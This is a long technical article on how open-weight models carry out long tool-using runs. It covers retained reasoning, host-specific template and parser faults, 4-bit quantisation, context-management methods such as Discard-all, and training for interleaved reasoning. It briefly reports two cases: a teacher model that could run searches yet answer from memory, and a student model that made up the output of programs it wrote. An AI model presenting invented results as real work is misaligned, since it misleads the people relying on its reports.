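Independent measurements are scarce. Hosts such as Together AI and client developers such as chat-ui's report that quality drops but give no scores. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka finds MiniMax's result intuitive, because a long run produces partial conclusions and rejected hypotheses that are hard to reconstruct, but he did not repeat the experiment. A Hugging Face article on V4's release left open whether the benefits of the model's interleaved thinking would carry over to harnesses unlike those it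 was trained for.

### What keeping reasoning costs

Old reasoning takes up space in the context window, and Moonshot AI charges for it as input. In the example with 850 tokens per step, it accounts for 35% of the tokens each step adds. A run that keeps old reasoning therefore fills the window sooner, and the harness then has to delete something anyway.

Deleting reasoning also makes the server process some text again. Servers save the computation for text they have already processed and reuse it if the next request begins with the same text. After 50 steps, the history in the example contains 44,500 tokens, not counting the final answer. If the user sends another message and the template keeps everything, the server only has to process the new part. If the template deletes the reasoning, the history shrinks to 29,500 tokens, but the first deletion comes right after the opening 2,000 tokens,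 so the server has to process the remaining 27,500 again. Z.ai gives this as one reason for keeping reasoning, and tells developers to return it complete and in its original order, since any edit can force the server to reprocess text.

Keeping the model's earlier reasoning also keeps its mistakes. In the shop example, the history contains both the guess that the import failed and its correction. If no result had contradicted the guess, the model would have reread it at every later step and might have treated it as established. Without the old reasoning, the model would have had to look at the evidence again, though the tool calls that followed from the mistake would remain in the history and could still suggest it.

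In MiniMax's tests, M2 scored higher on all five benchmarks when it could reread its earlier reasoning, including its mistakes. The scores therefore already include any harm from rereading those mistakes. But an average can hide individual runs that would have gone better with a fresh start, most likely those that went wrong early and continued for a long time.

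## Why the same weights act differently on different servers

The chat template is only one of the things that a server has to get right. Anyone may host an open-weight model, and many users rent access from a host instead of running the model themselves. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found 24 hosts offering at least one DeepSeek model in late 2025. Most hosts charged about the same for a popular model, but they differed in speed, error messages and the size of the context window. A host that halves the window roughly halves the number of steps before a run fills it. (Several of the authors work on a service that routes requests between hosts, so they have an interest in finding differences.)

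Benchmark scores can also differ between hosts. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the AIME at eleven hosts. Six scored 93.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80% and CompactifAI 36.7% (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*). CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. Azure ran an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so the model always reasoned at medium effort instead of high. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure's score rose to 93.3%.

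The server uses a template to produce the prompt and a parser to divide the model's output into reasoning, tool calls and answer. A mathematics problem needs only one completion, but a run with tools repeats both operations at every step, and a mistake in either can end the run.

### Errors in the prompt

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* follows a developer who ran the non-thinking K2 0905 on vLLM and compared it with Moonshot's own server. Moonshot's server produced 1,286 valid tool calls from 4,000 test requests. vLLM produced 218.

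The biggest fault was that the prompt didn't end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The template adds this marker only if the server passes a certain option. For security, vLLM passes only options that the template function declares by name, and Kimi's function didn't declare this one, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying, and a harness that received this text would have ended the run at the first step. The developer found the fault by building the prompt separately and sending it straight to the model, which made most of the failures disappear.

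The next fault appeared only when the history already contained tool calls. A message with a tool call often has no other text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item, and Kimi's template printed the whole list, brackets included, into the prompt. A single-step test would never trigger this, but a long run could add another stray list to the prompt at every step.

Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* describes a similar problem with K2.5. Some client programs send "null" when a message has no reasoning, and the template inserted the word "null" into the prompt. The model then started using the word in its replies and called tools less reliably. Fireworks now removes these empty fields before applying the template.

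### Calls that the parser misses

A server can drop a correct tool call if its parser doesn't recognise the call's format. Kimi K2 gives each call an ID containing the tool's name and a number, such as "functions.search:2". If the history contains an ID in another style, such as "search:0", the model may copy that style. vLLM's parser required the full stop after "functions" and discarded any call without it. Moonshot's server avoids this by renaming old IDs before the model reads them.

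A server can also lose a thinking model's tool call by parsing it as reasoning. Some thinking models need one parser for reasoning and another for tool calls, and the host has to select both, as NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)* explains. A thinking model normally closes its reasoning with a marker before it writes a call. If it writes the call first, the reasoning parser can treat the call as more reasoning. The 8-bit version of GLM-5.1 does this when the prompt is longer than about 8,000 tokens, according to jatseng-ai in *reasoning*, a proposed change to vLLM. In the earlier example with 850 tokens per step, a run would pass that length at step 9. When the parser misses the call, the server labels the completion "stop" instead of "tool_calls", so the harness treats the run as finished and the model appears to the user to have stopped early.

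One remedy is to treat the marker that opens a tool call as the end of the reasoning, even if the model has not closed its reasoning. A pull request on GitHub does this for Kimi K2 models in SGLang, another program for serving models.

### Invalid calls

Each tool's description includes a schema that specifies the names and types of its arguments. A call can reach the harness and still fail because an argument is missing or the tool doesn't exist. Moonshot's sample harness looks up the tool by name and passes it whatever arguments the model wrote, so a single invalid call crashes the program. A more careful harness returns an error message, and the model can try again, though this uses a step.

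After Moonshot corrected its template, vLLM produced many more valid calls, but also more invalid ones:

| | Moonshot's server | vLLM before | vLLM after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid tool calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |

(The text of the article gives 971 and 316 for the last column.) Almost a quarter of the calls after the fixes were invalid. Some of them named a tool that appeared in the conversation history but wasn't available in the current request. The model itself makes this mistake, but users of Moonshot's server don't see it because a component called the Enforcer blocks any token that would lead to an unavailable tool. vLLM had no such component at the time. Moonshot's perfect record therefore depends on both the model and its server, and someone who downloads the weights gets only the model.

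Overly rigid enforcement can itself cause errors. Fireworks warns that a server that requires arguments in a fixed order will break valid calls.

### Replies that end too early

A model ends its output by generating a special token. Fireworks found that K2.5 sometimes generated this token in the middle of its reasoning, before the tool call. This happened under load, in about 1% of the requests that needed a tool. Fireworks now blocks the token until the reasoning is over, and says that Moonshot's server does something similar.

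Overloaded servers can also return nothing. When K2.5 came out, a badly configured gateway at Fireworks answered some requests with a success code and an empty body. Client programs usually retry after an error, but a success code doesn't normally trigger a retry. Li, He and colleagues observed the same fault among the hosts they studied.

### 4-bit weights

Hosts can also quantise the weights, which means rounding them to fewer bits than the 16 developers usually use in training. Using 4-bit weights takes a quarter of the memory of 16-bit weights and speeds up generation because the server has less data to read for each token. Moonshot AI reports that this makes K2 Thinking generate text roughly twice as fast.

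K2 Thinking stores most of its parameters, the weights of its specialised sub-networks, in a format called INT4. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) describes a public reproduction of the method, in which each group of 32 weights shares a scale and each weight becomes a whole number from −7 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.70, the scale is 0.10. A weight of 0.23 is then stored as 2, which the server reads back as 0.20.

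An error of 0.03 is small, but it affects every token, and a thinking model may build on tens of thousands of its own tokens. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) reports that rounding a finished model to few bits usually reduces accuracy a lot, especially on reasoning tasks. Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *ReQAT*, trace the failures of a 4-bit floating-point format mainly to tokens that have to be exact, such as digits and operators. They rounded the model's intermediate results as well as its weights, which is harsher than Moonshot's method. But tool calls contain many file names, IDs and numbers, so such errors could be especially harmful there.

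Moonshot addressed this with quantisation-aware training, which lets the model adapt to the rounding before release. During post-training, the model computes with the rounded weight, 0.20 in the example, while the training program keeps the original 0.23 and adjusts that. If several updates move it to 0.26, the model then computes with 0.30. Rounding is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and training would get no signal about which way to move the weight. LMSYS's version avoids this problem by treating the derivative as 1.

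All of Moonshot's published scores for K2 Thinking come from the INT4 version, which is the one people download. Scores from a 16-bit version would be for a model that outsiders couldn't run. A host can unpack the INT4 weights into a 16-bit format, but that doesn't restore the precision lost in rounding.

Running a model at higher precision wouldn't necessarily make it act more as it did in training. LMSYS trained a model with simulated rounding and then ran it without rounding. Its token probabilities differed more from those in training than when both training and running used rounding, because the weights had adapted to rounding errors that were no longer there. Rounding a model trained without it also caused a mismatch, which grew as training went on.

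Moonshot calls its quantisation lossless but doesn't publish 16-bit scores for comparison. Some outside support comes from LMSYS, which trained K2 Thinking further on mathematics problems and found that scores on the 2024 AIME were close whether the model generated its attempts with 4-bit, 8-bit or 16-bit weights. This is good evidence for Moonshot's claim in long reasoning, but it doesn't directly test long runs with tools.

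K3 also went through quantisation-aware training and stores its weights in a 4-bit floating-point format. Precision can vary between hosts for other models too. *Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services that offer gpt-oss-120b and attributes the gap between their AIME scores to faster 8-bit versions. The gap is 9.5 points in the paper's table but 12.5 in the caption.

### How rare faults add up

Most of these faults affect only a small share of calls, so short tests miss them. If a host corrupts a fraction p of calls at random and nothing repairs them, a run of n calls finishes without a corrupted call with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If one call in 200 is corrupted, that probability for a 300-call run is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%.

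| Corrupted calls | Untouched after 50 calls | Untouched after 300 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 74% |
| 1 in 200 | 78% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 5% |

If the harness and model repair nine out of ten corrupted calls, a host that corrupts 1 call in 200 does only as much damage as one that corrupts 1 in 2,000 without repair, and 86% of the long runs survive. Repair is easiest when the harness gets an error message, and unlikely when it treats a lost call as the end of the run.

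Real faults aren't independent, either. A malformed ID in the history makes another more likely, and GLM-5.1's misplaced calls begin only once the prompt is long. The formula gives a rough estimate, but it can't predict how a particular host will perform.

### Moonshot's Vendor Verifier

Moonshot built a public test, the K2 Vendor Verifier, to find such hosts. It sends a host a fixed set of conversations with tool descriptions and compares each reply with one from Moonshot's server, according to *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the EvalScope toolkit's guide to its own version of the test. Moonshot AI announced that it had extended the test to the thinking model in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025).

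The verifier has two main measures. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that are valid. The F1 score measures how closely the host's model matches Moonshot's in when it calls a tool. It is calculated as F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the host's calls made in cases where Moonshot's model also made one, and recall (R) is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host matched. After the fixes, vLLM had a precision of 82%, a recall of 85% and an F1 of 84%.

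Because models choose tokens partly at random, we shouldn't expect 100% agreement between servers. Even Moonshot's standard and "Turbo" services made different numbers of tool calls, 1,286 and 1,301.

That explanation doesn't apply to schema accuracy. Moonshot's server made no schema errors, while vLLM reached only 76% accuracy after the fixes. At vLLM's error rate, the first invalid call in an ordinary run would come at about the fourth call on average.

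Moonshot AI released a broader verifier with K2.6 in 2026. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes its six tests, the first of which checks that the host enforces the right sampling settings. The set includes the AIME maths exam because its long outputs reveal damage from quantisation and faulty caches that doesn't show up in short tests. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

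Neither version fully tests how a model handles a long run. The tool-call test checks one reply at a time, so it can't show whether a run recovers from an error. Fireworks notes that, for K2.5, this test runs only with thinking switched off. The coding test uses complete runs, but Moonshot hasn't released it.

### What this means for outside tests

A poor result from an outside tester may reflect the host more than the model. After K2 Thinking's release, Moonshot traced many reports of unexpected benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings, and it now enforces the correct settings on its own server. It also found a large gap in scores between its server and another host's on LiveBench, a general benchmark, and then similar gaps at many other hosts.

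Azure's corrected score and vLLM's counts before and after the fixes show that the problem is real, even though Moonshot sells access to its own servers and so has an interest in blaming other companies' servers. But hosts aren't responsible for every fault. Fireworks matched Moonshot's server on the verifier's tests and still saw unstable output when K2.5 combined thinking with tools. Fireworks believes this instability is a fault in the model.

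Careful testers therefore check the host first. METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that for open models it has to find a provider with "stable, correct inference". The provider must also agree not to keep any data, because some of METR's tasks are private. That requirement may rule out the most accurate host.

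Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2 Thinking API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists only two remaining hosts for K2 Thinking in late 2026, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure. Anyone who wants to repeat Moonshot's long runs now would probably have to use one of them or set up their own server, and would need to check the server's tool calls before trusting the result.

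## How a run continues when the context window fills up

K2 Thinking's context window holds 262,144 tokens, or about 870 per step over 300 steps. According to Kimi, the model could write up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning per step in Moonshot's search tests, for up to 300 steps. A run that used the whole allowance would contain 7.2 million tokens of reasoning, enough to fill the window 27 times.

No real run is likely to need that much, but search results can fill the window even when the model does little reasoning. In a Hugging Face discussion of K2.5's scores, someone speaking for Moonshot suggests returning only about 2,000 tokens per search and letting the model open the full page if it looks useful. Even then, 300 searches would return about 600,000 tokens.

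The earlier example assumed 500-token tool results. With 2,000-token results, and the same 300 tokens of reasoning and 50-token call, each step adds 2,350 tokens, and K2 Thinking's window is full after about 110 steps. To continue the run, the harness has to delete part of the history or replace it with something shorter, which is called context management.

### What the harness removes

When a new tool result pushes K2 Thinking's input past the 256K limit, Moonshot's harness hides all the earlier tool outputs. The reasoning and the calls stay, so the model can still see what it searched for and what it concluded, but not the pages it read. In the example, the first removal shrinks the history from about 260,000 tokens to about 40,000. The reasoning and calls keep accumulating, so the window fills again at about step 204 and once more at step 284.

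*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes three methods, which all start when the history reaches 80% of the 128K window. The Summary method condenses the trajectory and restarts the run from the summary. Discard-75% removes the first three quarters of the tool-call history, and Discard-all removes all of it.

DeepSeek's description of Discard-all mentions only tool calls, so it's unclear whether the method also removes the reasoning. Moonshot adopted it for K2.5's BrowseComp test and understood it to remove both. After a reset, K2.5 keeps the original question but nothing it has done since. A Hugging Face user asked how the model then avoids repeating failed searches. Moonshot's reply mentioned no safeguard against repeats, only a limit of 500 tool calls across all resets so that a run can't retry forever.

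MiniMax starts deleting much earlier. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that in M2.7's search tests, the harness dropped all of the model's replies and all tool results whenever the history passed 30% of the maximum context, or about 59,000 tokens.

| Model and test | Deletion starts at | What the harness removes | Steps before the first deletion, in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, search tests | about 59,000 tokens | All replies and tool results | 24 |
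| Kimi K2.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 96,000 | All tool results except the latest | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, BrowseComp | about 105,000 | Depends on the method | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5, BrowseComp | about 210,000 | Everything after the question | 88 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, tests with search | 262,144 | All earlier tool results | 110 |

The K2.5 thresholds come from Moonshot's answers in a second Hugging Face discussion. The numbers in the last column are based on an assumed 2,350 tokens per step, and all of them would be smaller with longer pages or more reasoning.

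### DeepSeek's BrowseComp experiment

DeepSeek tested its methods on BrowseComp, the web-search benchmark. Without context management, more than 20% of the test cases exceeded the window and V3.2 scored 51.4. Summary raised the score to as much as 60.2, with an average of 364 steps. Discard-all, the crudest method, reached 67.6. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes Summary as relatively inefficient and Discard-all as both efficient and scalable. (K2 Thinking's published BrowseComp score is also 60.2, but this is a coincidence. Moonshot obtained it by hiding tool results.)

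DeepSeek also tried using the extra computation in parallel. This baseline, called Parallel-fewest-step, ran N separate trajectories for each question and took the answer from the one with the fewest steps. This works without knowing the right answer because a model usually stops once it finds the information it needs and otherwise keeps searching. Discard-all scored about as well and used significantly fewer steps.

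The figures are hard to reconcile in detail. If exactly 20% of the runs overflowed and all of those failed, V3.2 got 64% of the remaining questions right (51.4 out of 80). Discard-all must then have led to correct answers in 81% of the overflowing runs (16.2 out of 20), even though these were presumably the harder questions. The average of 364 steps is also surprising, because if the runs that fitted in the window took 100 steps each, the other fifth would have needed about 1,400 each. Probably well over 20% of the runs reached the 80% trigger, and some of them continued for a very long time.

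Outside users have had mixed results when trying to get similar gains. One user on Hugging Face measured about 45 for K2 Thinking on BrowseComp without context management and about 53 when the harness kept only the most recent tool results. Moonshot replied that the user's scores were far below the normal range. The same user had measured about 45 for K2.5, for which Moonshot reports 60.6 without context management. The eight-point gain is still informative because both K2 Thinking scores came from the same set-up. Another user, in the second Hugging Face discussion, started context management at 80% of a 256K window and saw only a limited improvement.

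### Why starting over can beat a summary

DeepSeek doesn't explain why Discard-all did better. The most likely reason is that a reset gives the model another independent attempt. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of finding the answer in one window and recognises the answer when it finds it. At least one of four attempts then succeeds 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). Running them in parallel always takes four attempts, while running them one after another and stopping at the first success takes fewer than two on average. This would explain why Discard-all matched the parallel baseline with fewer steps.

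BrowseComp is well suited to this because its answers are hard to find but much easier to check. The benefit is smaller in practice than in the calculation, since there are some questions the model can't answer however often it tries. The benefit also depends on the model continuing to search when it hasn't found the answer, because a model that gives a wrong answer after 20 steps never reaches the reset.

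A summary makes the next attempt depend more on earlier ones. For example, a model trying to identify a scientist might reject the right person at step 15 because a web page gives the wrong year of birth. The summary would record that the model ruled this person out, but probably not which page it relied on, so every later attempt would start from that mistake. After a full reset, the model may make the same mistake again, but it may also come across the person through a different page and get the right answer.

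Writing a summary also uses tokens, and the summary takes up space in the next window. Its quality depends on the model, too. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V3.2's successor was worse than Claude Opus 4.6 at condensing long inputs into short summaries in a comparison on office tasks. If V3.2 had the same weakness, a better summariser might have narrowed the gap with Discard-all, so the result may not apply to other models. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, notes that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all use summaries by default, although studies have found that clearing old tool results is competitive.

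Deletion may also help because models often work better with shorter texts. Sandlund gave GPT-5.4 documents of different lengths and asked questions that required it to classify and count many entries. Its score fell from 0.718 at 10,000 tokens to 0.479 at 320,000. With only 30 questions at each length, the individual scores are imprecise, but the decline is fairly steady. On RULER, an easier test that is mostly about finding particular items in the text, GPT-5.4 scored about 0.95 at every length. A long history may therefore cause little trouble when the model needs one fact from an old page, but much more when it has to combine evidence from 80 pages.

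This could explain why MiniMax deletes at 30% of the window, but it can't explain the difference between Summary and Discard-all, because both leave the model with a short text. An experiment that restarted V3.2 with only a list of its previous searches would help separate the explanations. If the list improved on Discard-all, the model was wasting steps on repeated searches, and the problem with summaries would be the conclusions they carry over.

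### How much of a long run is one line of reasoning

When a harness uses Discard-all, a run of several hundred steps is a series of shorter runs. In the example, K2.5 would use up its 500 tool calls in six attempts, none longer than 88 steps. The model writes its final answer in the last attempt, without access to the earlier ones.

K2 Thinking's method preserves more. At step 300, the model can still read its reasoning from step 1, as long as the reasoning and calls alone fit in the window. This is much closer to a single line of reasoning over hundreds of steps, but the model can no longer reread the evidence for its conclusions. If it misread a date on a page at step 20, it has to open the page again to discover the error. Summarizing falls somewhere in between, because earlier reasoning carries over only if the summary includes it.

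Step counts alone are not enough to compare two long runs. V3.2's average of 364 steps with Summary is higher than the 300-step cap in Moonshot's tests of K2 Thinking, but V3.2 had a smaller context window and lost its full history whenever it passed 80% of that window. It would be more useful to know the number of steps since the last reset and what context was kept, but developers rarely publish either.

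These results also complicate the case for keeping old reasoning. In MiniMax's 2025 experiment, M2 scored 12.6 points higher on BrowseComp when it could reread its reasoning. Yet when MiniMax later tested M2.7 on the same benchmark, it discarded all the reasoning once a run reached 59,000 tokens. Both choices make sense if a partial history is worse than either a full history or none. Without its reasoning, M2 still had a long list of calls and results, but no record of why it had made the calls. A full reset also removes the calls and results, so the model's history looks like the start of any other run.

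Most of the published evidence on resets comes from web search, where starting over does little harm because searching doesn't change anything. Resets are riskier in tasks with side effects. If a model has entered grades for half a class when the harness resets its history, it has to check the course system to find out which students are left. If it has been sending emails, it may send them twice. Coding falls between these cases, since the edited files survive but the reasons for the edits may not. DeepSeek expects context management to help in the MCP tests, where V3.2 often overflowed its window, but left this to future work.

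### Attention designs that make longer windows affordable

A larger window postpones all of these problems, but the compute that attention requires limits how large a window can be. With the sparse attention in DeepSeek-V3.2, each new token attends to only 2,048 earlier ones, or one in 64 at the end of a 128K window. To add this to an existing model, DeepSeek first trained only the indexer, which selects those tokens, to imitate the model's full attention. It then trained the whole model on 944 billion tokens with the selection switched on. The change reduced the compute needed for long runs but left the window at 128K, so V3.2 still needed context management.

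MiniMax also tested sliding windows on agent tasks. After fine-tuning, the sliding-window version scored 28.7 on the Chinese BrowseComp, compared with 32.8 for full attention, and 21.0 compared with 32.5 on the telecom part of τ²-bench. But it scored about five points higher than full attention on xBench and the retail part of τ²-bench. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* concludes that the damage appears mostly beyond 32K tokens. A run of hundreds of steps spends most of its time beyond that length.

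The newer designs compress old text instead of ignoring it. DeepSeek-V4 alternates between two kinds of layer. The first merges the stored data for each small group of tokens into a single entry and selects the most relevant entries, much as V3.2 selects tokens. The second merges far larger groups and attends to all the resulting entries. Both keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these tend to matter most.

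Kimi K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers, according to Moonshot AI. Each of these layers keeps a fixed-size state and updates it with every new token, letting some of the old content fade. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that the compute needed to process a token in such a layer doesn't grow with the length of the text. The other 24 layers use a form of attention that can still look up individual earlier tokens. Moonshot trained K3 with contexts of up to a million tokens, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

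A model that accepts a million tokens may not use them all equally well. V4's retrieval from its context is very stable up to 128K tokens and then visibly declines, though *DeepSeek-V4* calls it still strong at a million. For K3, Moonshot reports benchmark scores at a million tokens but no direct measurements of how the attention layers behave.

### What million-token windows changed

Both companies still use context management in their search tests. DeepSeek ran V4 on BrowseComp with Discard-all and limits of 512K tokens and 500 steps. If DeepSeek kept the 80% trigger, the first reset would come at about 420,000 tokens, or step 178 in the example, compared with step 44 for V3.2. V4-Pro scored 83.4, but DeepSeek doesn't give a score without the resets.

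Moonshot AI does make that comparison for K3. With the full million-token window and no context management, K3 scored 90.4 on BrowseComp. With compaction at 300,000 tokens, using a method from Anthropic's Claude tests, it scored 91.2. The difference is too small to show that compaction helps. V3.2 had gained 16 points from Discard-all, but K3 could have gained at most 9.6. Its score of 90.4 is the clearest evidence that an open model can do this kind of search well without deleting anything from its context. In the example, K3's window holds about 445 steps.

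Compaction still saves money, because the model has to read the whole history at every step. At K3's launch, Moonshot charged 30 cents per million tokens for input that its servers had already processed. In the example, the model reads about 188 million tokens of history over 400 steps, which costs about $56. If the harness replaced the history with a very short summary each time it reached 300,000 tokens, the model would read about 58 million tokens, which would cost about $17.

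Developers can also avoid filling the window by dividing the work. Moonshot trained K2.5 to hand parts of a task to other agents, each with its own context. Sandlund went further with a small Qwen model that could read only 8,000 tokens at a time but could start fresh copies of itself. After training on worked examples, it roughly matched GPT-5.4 on the counting questions at 80,000 and 320,000 tokens, but was nine points behind at 160,000. Models without this training used the same tools badly, with some trying to read the whole document themselves and others passing the original question on to a copy.

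## First training: getting a model to reason between calls at all

A thinking model with access to a tool won't necessarily use it. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen3 thinking models a Python interpreter and a set of hard mathematics problems called BeyondAIME. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.07 calls per problem, and the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 0.00. Accuracy still fell from 54.3% to 50.3% for the smaller model and from 66.0% to 58.0% for the larger one, so merely offering the tool seems to have disturbed their reasoning.

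When the larger model did run code, it could be too late to help. In one counting problem it reasoned to an answer of 75.625, which can't be right because a count is a whole number. It then wrote a program with the same mistaken assumptions. The program rounded the result down, and the model answered 75 instead of the correct 88.

Reinforcement learning can't fix this by itself, because it can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some of the model's attempts. Developers therefore begin with a cold start, usually supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example trajectories by predicting each next token.

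Examples of reasoning between tool calls are scarce. *Kimi K2* (2025) notes that multi-step reasoning, long-term planning and tool use are all rare in natural data. People seldom write down every search they make and what they thought of each result. Public collections of tool calls exist, but Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) report in *ToolMind Technical Report* that these lack written reasoning and multi-turn exchanges. DeepSeek had plenty of data on reasoning without tools and tool use without reasoning, and needed a way to combine the two.

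### DeepSeek's three prompts

DeepSeek used instructions to get its model to reason between tool calls. *DeepSeek-V3.2* illustrates the method with three system prompts and a small programming problem (swap every two neighbouring items in a linked list).

| Prompt | What it tells the model | What the model should write |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reason first, between tags that mark the reasoning, then give the program | Reasoning, then the answer |
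| Tool use | Run Python in a notebook that keeps its variables between calls, using a fixed call format | Several calls, then the answer |
| Combined | Use Python several times during the reasoning, at most 20 times, and never in the final answer | Reasoning with calls inside it, then the answer |

The combined prompt also tells the model to call the tool early, to prefer running code to reasoning in words, and to keep its reasoning short. DeepSeek assumed that a model that follows instructions well and had learned both habits separately could combine them when told to.

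DeepSeek concedes that the resulting reasoning may not be robust and says the model "occasionally" produces the wanted trajectories. It gives no rate, but even a low one can be enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Suppose the model reasons between calls in 5% of its attempts, and training uses 16 attempts per task. Then 56% of the groups of 16 contain at least one such attempt (1 − 0.95¹⁶). At a rate of 0.1%, fewer than 2% do. If the interleaved attempt gets the right answer and most of the others don't, training reinforces it strongly. The main reward is for the answer, so interleaved reasoning becomes more common only if it helps the model get answers right.

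### MiniMax's filtered runs

According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, MiniMax used complete interleaved trajectories from the start. It collected them by rejection sampling, which means generating many attempts at each task, scoring them and discarding the poor ones. The remaining examples, which cover chat, reasoning, code and office work, then went through several rounds of cleaning.

For web research and office tasks, other strong models generate the attempts. MiniMax rotates these teacher models and varies the harness from run to run, so that M2 doesn't depend on one arrangement of tools. It keeps a search run only if the pages the teacher retrieved support the answer. Without that check, a teacher could run searches but answer from memory, and M2 would learn to do the same.

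When the task is to build an application, the teacher also gets detailed instructions from human experts, who tell it, for example, to write a specification first, keep a to-do list and test the result. MiniMax removes parts of these instructions before training M2 on the teacher's run, so M2 learns to work this way without being told.

A run that ends well can still contain bad steps, and a model trained to imitate the run learns those too. Yang and colleagues therefore had a language model judge each step as well as the whole run. If step 7 of a 12-step run is a mistake, the model being trained doesn't learn to produce it, but that step stays in the history when the model trains on step 8, so it can learn to recover from the mistake.

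Training on Yang and colleagues' full collection of about 369,000 samples raised Qwen3-14B's average on τ²-bench from 40.7 to 49.1, although its telecom score fell slightly. Some of the gain may come from practice on similar tasks, because the collection includes training data from τ-bench, the benchmark's predecessor. Yang and colleagues built their new conversations from chains of only 5 to 20 tools, far short of runs of hundreds of steps, and had a language model invent the tools' results.

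Failed runs can also help produce training data. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on the language model of the same name, describes training a preliminary model and looking for the decisions where its failed runs tended to go wrong. The developers created similar situations, obtained a corrected action for each, and added these examples to the complete trajectories. They used the preliminary model only to make data, and trained the final model starting again from the pretrained one.

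### Specialists as teachers

After DeepSeek's cold start, the model reasons between tool calls, but not reliably. To turn this behavior into good training data, DeepSeek uses large-scale reinforcement learning to train specialist models from the same base in six domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general tool use, coding with tools, and search. The specialists then generate examples, and the final model learns from the combined set.

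DeepSeek reports that a model trained on these examples performs only marginally worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning closes the gap. One advantage of using specialists is that it doesn't matter if training on search makes the search specialist worse at mathematics, since nobody will use it for mathematics. The drawback is that each domain needs a separate training run.

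Moonshot also trains its models on answers from earlier ones. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) lists Kimi K2, K2 Thinking and unreleased expert models as sources of example answers for K2.5's supervised stage, with human annotation and several stages of checking. K2.5 could therefore learn to reason between calls by copying K2 Thinking, which already did so.

Images were harder, because Moonshot had few good examples of a model using tools to examine a picture. It therefore used only text in the supervised stage, including code that manipulates images. In preliminary tests, adding visual examples gave much worse results, possibly because the examples were poor. K2.5 still learned to measure and count things in pictures by writing programs, though it sometimes ignored the image until reinforcement learning corrected this. As in DeepSeek's case, reinforcement learning needed only a rough first version of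 the behaviour to improve on.

According to published notes on Moonshot AI's K3 report, K3 again starts with supervised training. Moonshot AI then uses reinforcement learning to train nine experts, each for one combination of domain and reasoning effort. The experts teach the final model through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teachers provide the probability they would have given each token. DeepSeek's final model instead learns to copy runs that the specialists wrote. The difference could matter in long runs, because a student that only copies good runs rarely sees the situations its own mistakes lead to.

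### An independent recipe

The developers of the large models publish few experiments on this stage. Cheng and colleagues tested several of its design choices separately, using much smaller models.

The researchers first compared two teachers, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2.7, which were about equally accurate on competition mathematics. gpt-oss-120b used Python on 99.7% of the problems and wrote short pieces of code that built on earlier results. M2.7 used Python on 66.4% and wrote longer, self-contained programs. The researchers then trained two copies of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each on 16,000 trajectories from one teacher. The student of gpt-oss-120b averaged 29.3 calls and 37,200 tokens per problem, while M2.7's student averaged 1.2 calls and 68,300 tokens and was less accurate. A small model can reliably write a few lines of code, but it tends to make errors in long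 programs and then uses its tokens to debug them.

With gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, they varied the examples. All the scores below are for the small model with Python available.

| Training | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 50.3 |
| Tool runs on random problems | 69.6 | 52.3 |
| Tool runs on problems where Python helped the teacher | 75.0 | 53.5 |
| The same, mixed with runs without tools | 78.3 | 53.0 |
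| The same mix, without runs over 16,000 tokens | 82.5 | 53.3 |
| Finished model, after reinforcement learning | 86.7 | 71.3 |

Choosing better examples helped a lot on HMMT, a mathematics competition for school students, but made almost no difference on BeyondAIME. The main reason for mixing in runs without tools was that training only on tool runs made the model worse at working without them. Its accuracy on BeyondAIME without Python dropped from 54.3% to 34.1%, and it ran out of tokens on 44% of the attempts. It had started writing programs in its reasoning and making up their output. With the mixture, accuracy recovered to 49.0%.

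Removing long examples improved the HMMT score. According to Cheng and colleagues, this is because the student otherwise imitates the length of the teacher's runs as well as their content. Training a model on 300-step examples may therefore not be enough to produce useful 300-step runs.

The length of supervised training also mattered. Within the first pass through the examples, the 30-billion-parameter model learned to call Python often, but its accuracy fell because many of the calls were repeated checks or loops. With more training, the calls became useful and accuracy rose. Later still, the model began to pick up its teacher's quirks.

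The researchers started reinforcement learning from versions of the model trained for 1, 8 and 16 passes. The 8-pass version trained stably, but the other two collapsed. Before reinforcement learning, the 16-pass version had solved more problems on the first try than the 8-pass version, so choosing the most accurate model would have meant choosing one that later collapsed.

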